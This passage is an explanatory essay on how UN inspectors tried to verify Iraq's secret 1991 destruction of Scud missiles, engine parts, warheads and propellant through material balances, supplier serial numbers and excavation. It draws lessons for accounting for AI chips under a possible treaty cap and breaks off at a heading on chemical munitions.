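# Iraq's unverified destruction of weapons in 1991 and what it teaches about accounting for AI chips

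## Iraq's secret destruction of 1991 and the accounting problem it created

In the summer and autumn of 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War, Iraq secretly destroyed a large part of the missiles, chemical munitions and biological weapons that the United Nations Security Council had ordered it to give up under international supervision. Iraq did not admit this until March 1992. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Council had created to verify the elimination of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, called it "unilateral destruction", meaning destruction by the inspected state without outside observers. UNSCOM then spent more than six years trying to establish whether the destruction had happened as Iraq claimed, and never fully settled the question.

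### What the Security Council ordered

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on 3 April, set the terms of the ceasefire. It covered all of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, all its stocks of agent (the poison, microbe or toxin that a shell or bomb carries), all its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the plants that produced them. Iraq had to accept that all of these would be destroyed, removed or rendered harmless under international supervision. Parallel paragraphs made the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responsible for the nuclear side.

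The procedure consisted of disclosure, verification and supervised destruction. Iraq had fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of everything on the list. UNSCOM would then inspect the declared sites and any others it chose. Iraq would hand its chemical and biological items to UNSCOM for disposal and destroy its own missiles under UNSCOM's supervision. The Council evidently expected this to be quick. It gave the Secretary-General 45 days to draw up a plan, which was to allow another 45 days for the handover once the Council had approved it. The Council also penalized delay by barring other countries from importing Iraqi goods, including oil, until it agreed that Iraq had met the resolution's demands on weapons.

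In *Resolution 707 (1991)*, of 15 August, the UN Security Council condemned Iraq for violating its obligations and demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of its weapons programmes. Iraq's later declarations were named after this phrase, as Full, Final and Complete Disclosures (FFCDs). Resolution 687 had asked mainly for a list of objects and their locations, but the Council now wanted an account of whole programmes and access to the records behind them. It also told Iraq to stop concealing or destroying anything that belonged to the programmes. Although each FFCD was supposed to be final, Iraq had submitted eleven by September 1997, with five on biological weapons, three on chemical weapons and three on missiles, according to a United Nations chronology of UNSCOM's work.

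### From the secret destruction to the end of inspections

In its first declaration, on 18 April 1991, Iraq listed 53 long-range missiles and some chemical weapons, and said it had no biological weapons programme. It revised the missile and chemical entries in May, and UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 operational missiles in early July.

These declarations were deliberately incomplete. The fullest account is UNSCOM's report of January 1999, which the Council circulated at the request of two ambassadors (Türk and van Walsum, 1999, *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands and Slovenia*). According to the report, a high-level committee that included the Deputy Prime Minister, Tariq Aziz, decided in the spring of 1991 to hand over only part of the arsenal, chiefly the least modern part. Iraq would keep its production capability and technical documents,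 hide the number and type of its chemical and biological missile warheads, and deny that it had ever had an offensive biological programme. UNSCOM deduced this policy from a range of evidence, including the false declarations.

The committee changed course within about three months. In June 1991, after a confrontation at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, IAEA inspectors photographed nuclear production components that Iraq had kept back. In late June, according to UNSCOM, the committee decided to secretly destroy some of the retained weapons in a way that would prevent anyone from later establishing exactly what or how much had been destroyed. Iraq destroyed 85 missiles in mid-July and October. The October destruction came after resolution 707, so it violated two resolutions.

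On 19 March 1992, after UNSCOM had indicated that it had evidence of weapons left over from the supervised destruction, Iraq admitted that it had kept back missiles and chemical weapons, and said that it had destroyed most of them in the summer of 1991. It still concealed its biological weapons, and only in August 1997 did it move the destruction of five launchers from July 1991 to October. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, later set out what Iraq had declared in 1991 beside what it had kept. Butler (1998), in *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council*, gave these figures:

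| Item | Declared to UNSCOM | Retained by Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Conventional warheads | 18 | 83 |
| Special warheads (for chemical or biological agent) | 30 | 45 |
| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 |
| Chemical weapons, empty and filled | 38,000 | 46,000 |
| Biological weapons | 0 | all |

Iraq had therefore withheld about two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons. The missile count is the firmest of these figures, but sources still differ on it. The United Nations chronology records that Iraq admitted to 89 undeclared missiles in March 1992, while UNSCOM's later reports use 85. The warhead count varied much more. Butler reported 83 conventional warheads, but the report that Türk and van Walsum forwarded seven months later lists 165, imported and Iraqi-made combined, that Iraq said it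 had destroyed on its own. UNSCOM noted in that report that Iraq had changed its warhead declarations several times.

UNSCOM did not at first treat the admission as a serious problem. In 1992 it found the available evidence consistent, to some extent, with the rest of Iraq's account. It came to distrust that account as it received reports that some items had been diverted from the destruction. Its distrust grew most after August 1995, when the defection of Hussein Kamel, the general in charge of Iraq's weapons programmes, brought a large cache of documents to light. UNSCOM then had to withdraw favourable conclusions it had reported to the Council, most of which relied on taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

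The biological programme took longest to emerge. In August 1991 Iraq admitted to some research "for defensive military purposes", and it kept to that account for almost four years. On 1 July 1995 it admitted to an offensive programme but still denied having put agent into weapons. It admitted that too in August. UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and never went back.

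In a letter to the Security Council of 17 November 1997, which Butler quoted to the Council, Iraq stated that the destruction "was carried out entirely unrecorded", because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". That reason is hard to believe, because when Iraq destroyed the weapons, it was under orders to do so in front of witnesses. The claim that nothing was recorded also conflicts with Iraq's earlier conduct. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996) cites Iraq's weaker claim that the operations "had not been fully documented", and Iraq had given UNSCOM an inventory of the destroyed missiles in late 1995, so some records existed. How many more there were, and whether Iraq was withholding them, remained in dispute for as long as UNSCOM worked.

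Supervised destruction would have avoided this dispute. At Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons plant, UNSCOM oversaw the disposal of stocks between June 1992 and May 1994. It could afterwards report a total of over 480,000 litres of agent destroyed across its whole chemical destruction effort. In the secret destruction, Iraq destroyed weapons before declaring them, so UNSCOM had to verify declarations about objects that no longer existed. In 1999 it complained that this had forced it to do forensic work that nobody had intended it to do.

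### The material balance

UNSCOM's main method was a kind of bookkeeping. A material balance sets everything that a state has acquired against everything it has disposed of and everything it still holds:

**imports + production = use + losses + destruction + present holdings**

The left side is the opening balance, the total from which the account starts. If every figure is true the two sides are equal. Inspectors, however, can enter on the right only what they are able to confirm, and that usually leaves a difference:

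**unaccounted for = (imports + production) − (confirmed use + confirmed losses + confirmed destruction + confirmed holdings)**

"Unaccounted for" means that inspectors could not confirm what happened to an item, not that they knew it still existed.

A hypothetical state declares 100 rockets, 80 imported and 20 made at home. It says it fired 50 in a war, destroyed 20 in front of inspectors and blew up the remaining 30 on its own, leaving none. These figures add up to the declared 100. The inspectors accept the war figure because they have seen the army's firing log, and they watched the 20 rockets being cut up. They then dig where the state says it blew up the other 30 and identify the remains of 24. That leaves 100 − (50 + 20 + 24) = 6 rockets unaccounted for.

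At least four different histories would produce that same six.

| Source of the gap | What really happened | Rockets still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| False disposal claim | The state blew up 24 and hid six | 6 |
| False opening balance | The factory made only 14 rockets and reported 20 to meet its quota | 0 |
| Bad records | The army fired 56 rockets and logged 50 | 0 |
| Measurement error | The state blew up all 30, and six broke into pieces too small to identify | 0 |

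In the second and third cases, officials need not have lied to the inspectors. If they kept no log of the demolition, they would get the figure of 30 by subtracting everything else from 100, and would pass on an old error in good faith. Inspectors could distinguish between these histories only with evidence from outside the account, such as the supplier's delivery notes, the factory's purchases of parts, or a second, more careful dig. The causes can also combine. If a factory overstated its output by six and an army overstated its firing by six, the books would still balance.

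A false opening balance can do more damage than a gap, because the account can balance while weapons remain hidden. Suppose the factory in the example made 30 rockets but the state declared only 20. The state fires 50, destroys 20 under supervision, blows up another 30 and shows the inspectors the remains of all 30. Every declared rocket is accounted for and every claim about disposal is true, but the state still has ten hidden rockets.

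UNSCOM met a version of this problem in July 1998, when inspectors found an Iraqi document on the consumption of "special" munitions in the 1980s. Iraqi officials took it back from the chief inspector and did not return it. According to the report that Türk and van Walsum sent to the Council, the document's figures meant that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in that decade than it had declared. UNSCOM's chemical account started from the number of weapons left in 1991, which depended on subtracting wartime use from the earlier total. If Iraq had dropped 6,000 fewer bombs, up to 6,000 more could have been left over, and UNSCOM concluded that the document invalidated this starting point. The document did not show that the bombs still existed in 1998, or even in 1991, because a clerk's error, or bombs lost or discarded without a record, could also explain the discrepancy.

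In the same report, UNSCOM acknowledged that in many instances its balances traced what had become of the totals Iraq had declared, without necessarily verifying those totals. It declined to draw up a balance for biological weapons, saying it had no firm basis for either side of the equation.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it omits nothing it should contain. Iraq's missile declaration of spring 1991, as revised, was accurate about the 48 operational missiles it covered, which UNSCOM saw destroyed. But it was incomplete because it omitted 85 others.

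Correctness and completeness need different checks. To test whether a list is correct, an inspector goes to the places on it and counts. Even careful counting cannot show what the list omits. To test whether the list is complete, the inspector has to start from another source, such as a supplier's sales ledger, an aerial photograph or a visit to a site that the state never mentioned. This is much harder, partly because it has no natural end, since there is always another place to look for undeclared sites.

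UNSCOM had the same difficulty in monitoring the shorter-range missiles that Iraq could lawfully keep, because it could check the missiles Iraq declared but did not know whether Iraq had declared them all. From 1994 UNSCOM fixed tamper-proof tags to the declared missiles and returned to check them, selecting up to a tenth of the tagged stock for each inspection. After 22 inspections for tagging and checking, it had found no forbidden modification of any tagged missile, which was good evidence that those missiles remained as declared. But UNSCOM had assumed that Iraq would declare every missile covered by the rules, and had so far chosen not to send teams specifically to test that assumption. It had also agreed from the start to leave one type of surface-to-air missile, the Volga, untagged because of Iraq's security concerns. After August 1995 Iraq disclosed that it had been secretly converting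 Volgas for use against ground targets.

A second case had a better outcome. UNSCOM rated Iraq's declarations under the missile monitoring plan as "generally complete and correct", with several exceptions. One was a plant for making ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient of solid rocket fuel. Iraq began developing the plant in 1995 without notifying UNSCOM, although the plan required it to. Inspectors came upon a pilot version in early 1996 at a site that was not on the monitoring list, so checks limited to listed sites would not have found it.

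Any agreement to limit AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use by the thousand to train and run AI models, would face the same difficulty. If several states agreed to cap the number that each may hold, some of the chips that each had bought or made would be gone before the first inspectors arrived. Owners would say that they had scrapped worn-out chips, lost others in a fire or in transit, sold some to a buyer who had since disappeared, or destroyed a batch to get under the cap. Each claim would lower the declared total, and a false one would leave working chips outside the agreement, where inspectors would have no reason to look for them. Many true claims would also be badly documented. Iraq at least knew in July 1991 that the Security Council wanted its missiles destroyed under supervision, whereas a firm that threw out old processors before anyone had proposed a cap would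 have had no reason to keep proof.

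## Supplier records and serial numbers for the imported Scud missiles

UNSCOM could check Iraq's declaration of its imported missiles against what the country that sold them said it had delivered. This became UNSCOM's most successful account, and by late 1997 UNSCOM had accounted for all but two of the 819 missiles.

The missiles were Scud-Bs, Soviet ballistic missiles with a range of up to 300 kilometres. Iraq imported them from 1974 to 1988. From 1987 it modified more than half of them into the Al Hussein, which could fly about 650 kilometres, far enough to hit Tehran. According to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document of the commission that replaced UNSCOM, Iraq declared the total of 819 in August 1991.

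### What the supplier provided

The Federation of American Scientists identifies the supplier as the Soviet Union, though UNSCOM did not name it in its reports. In the report that Türk and van Walsum forwarded, UNSCOM described the supplier's data as "essential" to the missile account. The data covered the deliveries and the serial numbers of engines and other components.

The delivery figures gave UNSCOM a starting count of imported missiles that did not depend on Iraq's declarations. Iraq had left imported missiles out of its declaration in the spring of 1991, but such omissions could not reduce this count.

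UNSCOM could use the serial numbers to track individual missiles. Suppose an Iraqi log recorded the firing of a missile with engine number 500 in 1988, and inspectors later dug engine 500 out of a burial pit. A plain count would show one missile fired and another destroyed. From the serial number, inspectors could tell that Iraq had counted the same missile twice and that another might still be hidden. But if Iraq had logged a missile as fired and hidden it instead, the serial numbers would not have exposed the false entry, because UNSCOM would have crossed that number off its list and found nothing in the pits to contradict the log.

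The opening balance also assumed that Iraq had only one supplier. Missiles from any other seller would not have appeared on that supplier's list. UNSCOM had heard reports of Scud-type missiles from other sellers but had no evidence to confirm them.

The missile supplier also confirmed how many mobile launchers Iraq had imported. In August 1997, UNSCOM identified remains of all ten imported combat launchers, although Iraq had given a false date for destroying some of them. Iraq had also bought ten 50-tonne trailers abroad that were suitable for building its own launchers, and the seller confirmed that all ten had reached Iraq. Iraq had converted six. UNSCOM saw three of the four spares, and in November 1997 Iraq said the fourth had been stolen. The seller could not say what had happened to it, and UNMOVIC was still asking for it in March 2003.

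### Where the 819 missiles went

UNSCOM divided the 819 missiles by what Iraq said had become of them, and recorded the evidence for each group in the report that Türk and van Walsum sent to the Council:

| What became of the missiles | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Used in the war with Iran, 1980–1988 | 516 | Iraqi documents; independent sources confirmed some firings, especially those at cities in early 1988 |
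| Used in tests and experiments, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents; independent sources confirmed a number of the test firings |
| Used in the Gulf War, January–March 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents; independent sources confirmed nearly all firings but disagreed with Iraq about a few |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | UNSCOM's own observation |
| Destroyed unilaterally, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents; laboratory work identified engines from 83 |
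| **Total** | **819** | **The supplier's data** |

UNSCOM watched the destruction of 48 missiles and identified the remains of another 83, for a total of 131, or about 16 per cent of all the missiles. For the other 686 it considered accounted for, it relied on Iraqi records. Outside confirmation of those records was nearly complete for the Gulf War but patchy for the years before.

Much therefore depended on Iraq's firing logs, which it called consumption diaries. The fullest description of how UNSCOM checked them is in Iraq's *Factual Report on the Implementation by Iraq of Its Obligations*, which Iraq wrote no earlier than October 1998 to defend its conduct on missiles. Inspectors first saw the diaries in October 1992, and UNSCOM asked to take them away in February 1994. Foreign laboratories examined them and, according to Iraq, found them authentic. That would be good evidence that Iraq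 had not forged the logs after the war to account for missing missiles, but officers could still have made false entries at the time.

The number of missiles unaccounted for fell as this work went on. The Federation of American Scientists reports that UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, said in March 1993 that inspectors could not account for 200 of Iraq's roughly 800 Scuds, and that UNSCOM later suspected Iraq of hiding between six and sixteen. By then the doubt was mainly about the 85 missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own.

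### Digging up the engines

UNSCOM chose to count these 85 missiles by their engines. A Scud has one engine and cannot fly without it, and the supplier had provided engine serial numbers to compare with the wreckage. In its October 1997 report to the United Nations, UNSCOM gave a "key numbered component of an engine" as an example of what it used to account for the missiles.

Other parts were less useful. Iraq said it had learned to make the whole airframe, including the fuel tanks and the instrument compartment, so a piece of fuel tank in a pit could have come from a missile the supplier never sold. In its work on Iraq's own missile production, UNSCOM found it practically impossible to account for the airframes, because Iraq had obtained the parts from too many sources and destroyed them too thoroughly, so it concentrated on engines and guidance instruments. Iraq said it had to import most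 engine components because it could not make them, which left fewer sources to check.

Even a pit full of engines could mislead. The *Factual Report on the Implementation by Iraq of Its Obligations* lists four doubts that UNSCOM raised at the end of 1996:

- Eight of the engines that Iraq said it had destroyed were missing from the debris.
- Six serial numbers on the Soviet list were missing from Iraq's records.
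- Iraq might have removed core parts from about 30 engines before blowing them up, to use in engines of its own.
- Iraq might have put Iraqi-made, training or already fired engines into the missiles it destroyed, and hidden the same number of working ones.

UNSCOM could not account for every missile by counting wreckage. An engine that had burned out on a test stand would leave wreckage much like that of an unfired one, and a hurried inspector would count it as a destroyed missile. UNSCOM needed to know which engine each piece came from, whether Iraq had fired that engine, and whether anything was missing.

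According to UNSCOM's account (United Nations, 1997), a team began digging at the burial site on 6 November 1996. It photographed and filmed each item, and its experts made a first assessment on site with Iraqi specialists. By 14 November the team had moved about half of the remains to UNSCOM's centre in Baghdad for shipment. General Amer Rashid, a senior Iraqi official, then told the chief inspector that nothing could leave the country. Iraq wanted the laboratory work done at home, but Ekéus replied that it had no suitable facilities.

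The dispute disrupted UNSCOM's timetable. Ekéus had hoped to present early results at a meeting in Baghdad that December, but his experts could only show that none of their analyses of Iraq's information brought the balance of missiles left after the Gulf War to zero. On 30 December the Security Council deplored Iraq's refusal. Iraq gave way in February 1997, after two days of talks in which the two sides also compared serial numbers to make sure they were working from the same data. The remains left Iraq in early March.

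Some went to a military laboratory in Huntsville, Alabama. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, specialists there tried to determine whether Iraq had replaced the original engines with inferior ones of its own. French and Russian laboratories also took part. Iraq says that it spent six months re-excavating the sites with heavy equipment and sent delegations to Russia to check the serial numbers of the recovered engines with the factory that had made them.

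UNSCOM eventually identified remains of engines from 83 of the 85 missiles. It reported this to the Council in October 1997, and on 21 November UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 imported missiles had been "effectively accounted for". The Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business in Iraq* (2003) explains the phrase as meaning that inspectors had verified each missile's destruction or use. UNSCOM's own table does not fully support that explanation, because it lists only Iraqi documents as evidence for the first eight missiles and for many of those that Iraq fired at Iran.

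Identifying an engine also did not show what had happened to the rest of the missile. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (1997), Iraq disputed UNSCOM's claim that Iraq had removed vital parts from some missiles before destroying them and used the parts in others. According to Iraq, UNSCOM was convinced that the bodies of 817 missiles had been destroyed by Iraq but was less sure about the vital parts.

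### Seven missiles made in Iraq

The supplier's list covered only the missiles the supplier had made, so UNSCOM could not use it to check those made in Iraq. In late 1995 Iraq gave UNSCOM an inventory of the missiles it had destroyed on its own. The inventory covered 85 imported missiles and also mentioned seven made in Iraq, which the army had held in 1991. No outsider had a record of how many missiles Iraq had produced.

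Iraq played down the seven, describing them first as training missiles or engines and then, in 1997, as seven "training" engines that it had made in April 1990 and given to an operational missile unit. It offered no documents to show that they were only for training. It said it had destroyed them along with the imported missiles, but inspectors, who had recovered thousands of pieces of the imported missiles, found no part of these seven. Iraq then said it had secretly removed the remains in March and April 1992 to hide its progress in making engines, but UNSCOM had no documents to support that either.

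The number was small, but it mattered because UNSCOM did not know how far Iraq's production had gone. Iraq had told its factories in early 1988 to plan for 1,000 missiles. In April 1990, the month it says it made the seven engines, it set up a new brigade to receive missiles, and one Iraqi document assigned various organisations to supply the missiles. When UNSCOM asked in November 1998 for the records on equipping the brigade, Iraq handed over 64 pages about personnel and items such as radios and cars.

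Iraq said it had produced no operational missiles by January 1991. In the letter to the Council, it argued that three of its four flight tests had failed and that it had used Russian parts in them. UNSCOM, however, noted in a June 1998 briefing that several of Iraq's static and flight tests had succeeded, and concluded that Iraq could make a limited number of missiles by late 1990. The briefing appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Missile-Related Issues* (2008). Neither account shows what the seven were. If they were only training engines, keeping their remains would have carried little risk for Iraq, except that they would have revealed a programme it was still concealing.

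Iraq may have had physical evidence all along. It told UNSCOM that it had found metal fragments of its own engines in August 1997, but refused to hand them over because UNSCOM wanted to analyse them abroad. It offered them to UNMOVIC in February 2003. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March, the day before the invasion began.

### Propellant as an indirect test

Inspectors who could not find a hidden missile could still look for the supplies it would need. A Scud burns a main fuel, TM185, with an oxidizer, AK27I. In Iraq, both were useful only for Scud-type missiles. UNSCOM left the liquid that starts the engine out of its accounting because it also worked in missiles Iraq was allowed to keep.

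UNSCOM reasoned that a state with no Scuds would have no use for Scud fuel, so any fuel Iraq had kept would suggest that it had also kept missiles. These could include missiles that inspectors could not detect by checking serial numbers, such as those Iraq had made itself or had falsely logged as fired.

Iraq's declared figures balance exactly:

| Tonnes of propellant | Main fuel | Oxidizer | Evidence |
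|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | 818 | 2,895 | No supporting documents |
| Used in launches and engine tests | 661 | 2,436 | Calculated from what the missiles needed; documents for most of the events |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 20 | 52 | UNSCOM's own observation |
| Destroyed unilaterally, August–September 1991 | 137 | 407 | No supporting documents |

The amounts in the last line total 544 tonnes. Iraq had imported about one tonne of fuel and three and a half tonnes of oxidizer for each missile, so the undocumented propellant would have filled more than 100 missiles.

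The account of the propellant was much weaker than the one for the missiles. No documents supported Iraq's import figures, and the propellant, being a liquid, had no serial numbers. The figure for propellant used was not independent evidence, since it came from multiplying the number of launches and tests by the propellant each required. If Iraq had falsely logged ten launches, the calculation would also have counted the propellant for those ten missiles as used. A record of the stock in 1991 could have exposed this, because inspectors could have compared the amount on hand with the amount that should have been left.

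UNSCOM knew of two inventory diaries covering the period of the destruction and asked for them repeatedly. Iraq said it could not find them, and that it would gladly have handed them over because they would have supported its case. Iraq had already damaged its credibility by changing its account of the propellant tanks at the destruction site. In 1991 and 1992 it said the tanks were empty, but when UNSCOM began to work out the balance, it said nearly half had been full.

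Iraq objected to the whole inquiry in the *Factual Report on the Implementation by Iraq of Its Obligations*. It said that UNSCOM inspectors had seen the remaining propellant in August 1991 and asked Iraq to destroy it, and that two later teams had gone to verify the destruction. It also asked what use propellant would be if UNSCOM had accounted for all the missiles, engines and launchers. That is a fair question about the 131 missiles that UNSCOM had watched Iraq destroy or had identified from remains. It has less force for the hundreds that only Iraqi logs recorded as fired, and none for missiles made in Iraq, which were the cases the propellant was supposed to test.

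Iraq's remaining argument was that any leftover propellant would have spoiled, but its figures for storage life varied. In June 1998 it gave seven years for the fuel and ten for the oxidizer, while in the *Factual Report* it gave no more than five years for either, citing the supplier's recommendations. The last shipment had arrived in 1988, so by any of these figures the propellant would have expired by the end of 1998. UNMOVIC investigated and concluded in 2003 that any leftover propellant would still be usable.

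### Iraq's account and UNMOVIC's doubts

Iraq more than once regarded the missile file as closed. It pointed out that in June 1995 UNSCOM had expressed confidence that Iraq no longer had any significant missile capability. Iraq believed that UNSCOM then used Hussein Kamel's defection as a pretext to reopen the file, changed its requirements whenever Iraq came close to meeting them, and so prolonged the sanctions. Iraq also said the laboratory tests had disproved UNSCOM's suspicions about the engines.

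Iraq has a good case that its imported engines were genuine. UNSCOM had suspected it of substituting worthless engines for working ones, but accepted 83 of the 85 as genuine after testing them. However, Iraq writes that it "agreed" to the foreign tests without mentioning that it had blocked them for months. UNSCOM also had good reason to look again after Hussein Kamel's defection in August 1995, because until then Iraq had concealed that it had built missile engines and tested them about 20 times. Iraq also claimed that all 819 imported missiles had been accounted for, although UNSCOM had accounted for only 817.

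In its working document of 6 March 2003, UNMOVIC concluded that it could not rule out that Iraq had kept some of the imported missiles. It based this less on the two missiles whose engines were missing than on 14 Scuds that Iraq said it had used up as targets before the Gulf War, in a project to develop a way to intercept missiles. Some of Iraq's papers supported the claim, but outside data confirmed only a very small number of the launches Iraq had declared for that period, and UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq would have used valuable weapons this way. These doubts do not show that the 14 survived, but they do show how much the finding of 817 depended on the firing logs.

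UNMOVIC also thought that the undocumented propellant and about 50 warheads missing from the excavated remains might indicate a hidden missile force. It asked Iraq for videotapes and tracking data from the interception project, and for two reports by the commander of the missile force. The report of 30 January 1991 could have shown how many missiles Iraq had near the end of the war, and the report of May 1991 how many it had just after the Council ordered it to give them up. Iraq had also tried to account for its missiles in papers that investigators recovered after the invasion. These papers listed the serial numbers of all 819 missiles, and according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Resolving the Retained Scud-Variant Missile Question*, Iraq had reportedly never disclosed them to the United Nations.

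## Counting and weighing what was blown up, melted or dumped

UNSCOM could identify engines from 83 of the 85 secretly destroyed Scuds because Iraq had blown the missiles up and buried the wreckage, which left recognisable pieces of engine. Iraq melted other items in foundries, said it had thrown some into rivers, and blew up others so thoroughly that nobody could tell how many there had been.

What UNSCOM could verify years later depended largely on the method of destruction. After an explosion, inspectors can often count the items if each one had a single sturdy part that survived. Melting destroys shapes and serial numbers, so inspectors can weigh and analyse the metal but cannot tell how many objects went into it.

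### Counting engine parts

Before the Gulf War, Iraq tried to build its own Scud-type engines, partly from imported components. It said it had secretly destroyed nearly all the remaining imported components between July and November 1991. In 1996 it admitted that it had held back the most important parts and tools, and said it had destroyed those in the spring of 1992.

UNSCOM began by looking for individual parts. According to the report that Türk and van Walsum forwarded, UNSCOM's first digs turned up far fewer parts than Iraq's inventories listed. Iraq then said it had dug up most of the missing parts in 1992 and melted them. Inspectors examined the resulting ingots, but these did not account for the parts either. Iraq then said it had dumped the rest in rivers, which UNSCOM searched in July 1998. Any of these explanations could have been true, but Iraq offered each one only after a search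 had failed.

The turbopumps, which force propellant into an engine's combustion chamber, show how much the method mattered. Iraq had ordered 305 from a foreign supplier and received 35, according to figures UNSCOM obtained from the supplier. Iraq said it had used 14 pumps in tests and destroyed 20, and that the manufacturer had kept the last one. But documents showed that all 35 had reached Iraq, and that two of them had arrived six months after Iraq said it had tested them (UNMOVIC, 2003).

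Iraq said it had melted at least 30 of the 35 pumps. Inspectors found evidence of three in the ingots and could not determine their origin without laboratory analysis. The starting count was as firm as the one for the Scuds, since the supplier had confirmed each. Yet UNSCOM identified engines from nearly all the missiles Iraq had blown up and almost none of the melted pumps.

UNSCOM also had no supplier's figure for the combustion chambers, which Iraq made itself. Iraq declared that it had made about 80, with nozzles, and had rejected 54 to 57 of them as faulty. It added that the number rejected was "not necessarily factual" and was an estimate based on expected production. Iraq said it had melted practically all of them, but the ingots did not contain the traces that inspectors expected.

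### Weighing the metal

UNSCOM could not count the parts, so it compared the weight of the metal Iraq said it had destroyed with the weight of what was left. UNSCOM estimated from information Iraq supplied in July 1998 that the engine components and production tools had weighed about 108 tonnes.

| How Iraq said it destroyed them | Declared tonnes | What UNSCOM recovered or saw |
|---|---|---|
| Blown up at Al Alam, 1991 | 35 | 13 tonnes; Iraq said local people had taken another 6, and that it had dug up and melted 15 |
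| Melted in foundries, 1991–1992 | 77, including the 15 from Al Alam | 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes |
| Cut up, 1992 | 8 | The damaged remains |
| Dumped in rivers, 1991 | 2 | 0.3 to 0.4 tonnes |
| Blown up at Nibai, 1991 | 1 | Small quantities |
| **Total, counting the 15 tonnes once** | **108** | **About 110 tonnes** |

The close match between the totals is much weaker evidence than it looks. The ingots weighed 12 tonnes more than the metal Iraq said it had melted. Unless Iraq's estimate was wrong, some of the metal in the ingots must have come from something else, and UNSCOM knew that the same foundries had been melting other material at the time. In the totals, the extra metal also offsets the six tonnes that local people had supposedly taken and most of what Iraq said it had dumped in rivers.

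Even an exact match in weight would have proved little. Suppose a state has ten pumps weighing 50 kilograms each. It hides two and melts the other eight together with 100 kilograms of scrap. The ingot weighs 500 kilograms, the same as if the state had melted all ten pumps.

Inspectors therefore looked for recognisable parts in the ingots, and found evidence of engine production in only 24 of the 91. The ingots averaged about a tonne, so 24 would weigh about 23 tonnes, less than a third of what Iraq said it had melted. This is only a rough guide, because parts that melted completely would leave no visible trace, and an ingot with a visible part could also contain scrap.

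UNSCOM acknowledged two more weaknesses in the method. Weighing lumped the key parts together with less important ones, so a few missing turbopumps would barely change the total. Inspectors also could not tell in most cases whether a piece of metal had come from a missile programme, so they had to take Iraq's word for it.

### Assessing what Iraq could have built

When weighing failed too, UNSCOM asked what Iraq could have built with the missing parts. A few hidden turbopumps would have mattered less if Iraq had never been able to assemble an engine.

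In July 1998, international experts meeting in Baghdad concluded that by the end of 1990 Iraq could assemble a limited number of engines, though it still had production problems. The missing parts therefore mattered, and the experts said Iraq still needed to account for the key ones. Their findings on gyroscopes, the instruments that help keep a missile on course, were more reassuring. UNSCOM could not draw up even a rough balance for guidance parts, but the experts judged that at the end of 1990 Iraq could neither make gyroscopes nor assemble them from foreign components.

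UNSCOM knew more about the machines that made the engine parts, because Iraq had kept many of them despite claiming in 1992 that the Gulf War had destroyed them all. UNSCOM tracked down more than a hundred machines and other major pieces of equipment, supervised the destruction of five in July 1995 and banned eleven others from missile work.

This kind of assessment can suggest the most that a state is likely to have built, but it cannot show what happened to any particular part. It also goes out of date as the state acquires more parts. Iraq continued to receive gyroscope components until November 1991, and in July 1995 a middleman shipped it gyroscopes for long-range missiles. UNMOVIC noted that as late as 1998 Iraq was having difficulty making a smaller engine based on the same technology as the Scud's, but thought Iraq could have built a few Scud-type engines from imported turbopumps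 and its own parts. In March 2003 UNMOVIC was still asking for the melted remains of the pumps so that it could analyse them.

### Warheads

Iraq had blown up its warheads, so UNSCOM could go back to counting. Between August 1997 and June 1998 it surveyed and excavated every site where Iraq said there might be warhead remains. It presumed it had collected everything there was to find, which made any shortfall harder to blame on an incomplete search.

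Counting worked best for the special warheads, which were meant to carry chemical or biological agent. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 45, and UNSCOM identified the remains of 43 to 45. But residues on some fragments and physical evidence at one site contradicted what Iraq had said about what the warheads contained and when it had destroyed them.

This count also depended on how many special warheads Iraq had made. Iraq declared 75 for combat use, of which it had destroyed 30 under supervision. According to UNMOVIC, the head of Iraq's main missile facility mentioned in August 1995 an order for 75 and a later order for 25 more. Another general said the total of 100 was a mistake. If Iraq did make 100, UNSCOM could have found all of the other 45 declared warheads and still have missed 25.

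A state can also plant remains. Iraq admitted adding nose cones to one of the declared destruction sites to convince UNSCOM that all the warheads were accounted for.

The conventional warheads left a larger gap. Iraq declared that it had destroyed 107 imported warheads, including those destroyed under supervision, and UNSCOM accounted for 83. For the warheads made in Iraq, UNSCOM counted the imported metal rings used in their structure. It expected 196 to 200 rings and accounted for 170 to 180. It put the overall shortfall at about 25 imported warheads and about 25 made in Iraq. The experts it consulted in February 1998 thought that production and acquisition records would be the best way to get a full account, but Iraq supplied none.

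The rings were a less reliable unit than they had seemed. Iraq had imported some finished rings and some that still needed machining, and the unfinished ones could go into either a warhead or the body of a missile. To be sure of the number of warheads, UNMOVIC would have had to account for all the unfinished rings. Iraq had several thousand of these in 1998 and used about half of them in a new type of missile while no inspectors were in the country. UNMOVIC concluded that an accurate count was no longer possible. Iraq insisted that it had made warheads only from the finished rings, and UNMOVIC was prepared to accept that basis for the count if the original production records supported it.

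In March 2003 Iraq offered to recount the warheads and to excavate the sites again jointly with UNMOVIC. It also named eight people who it said had transported and destroyed the warheads in 1991. UNMOVIC was not sure any of this would help.

### Chemical munitions

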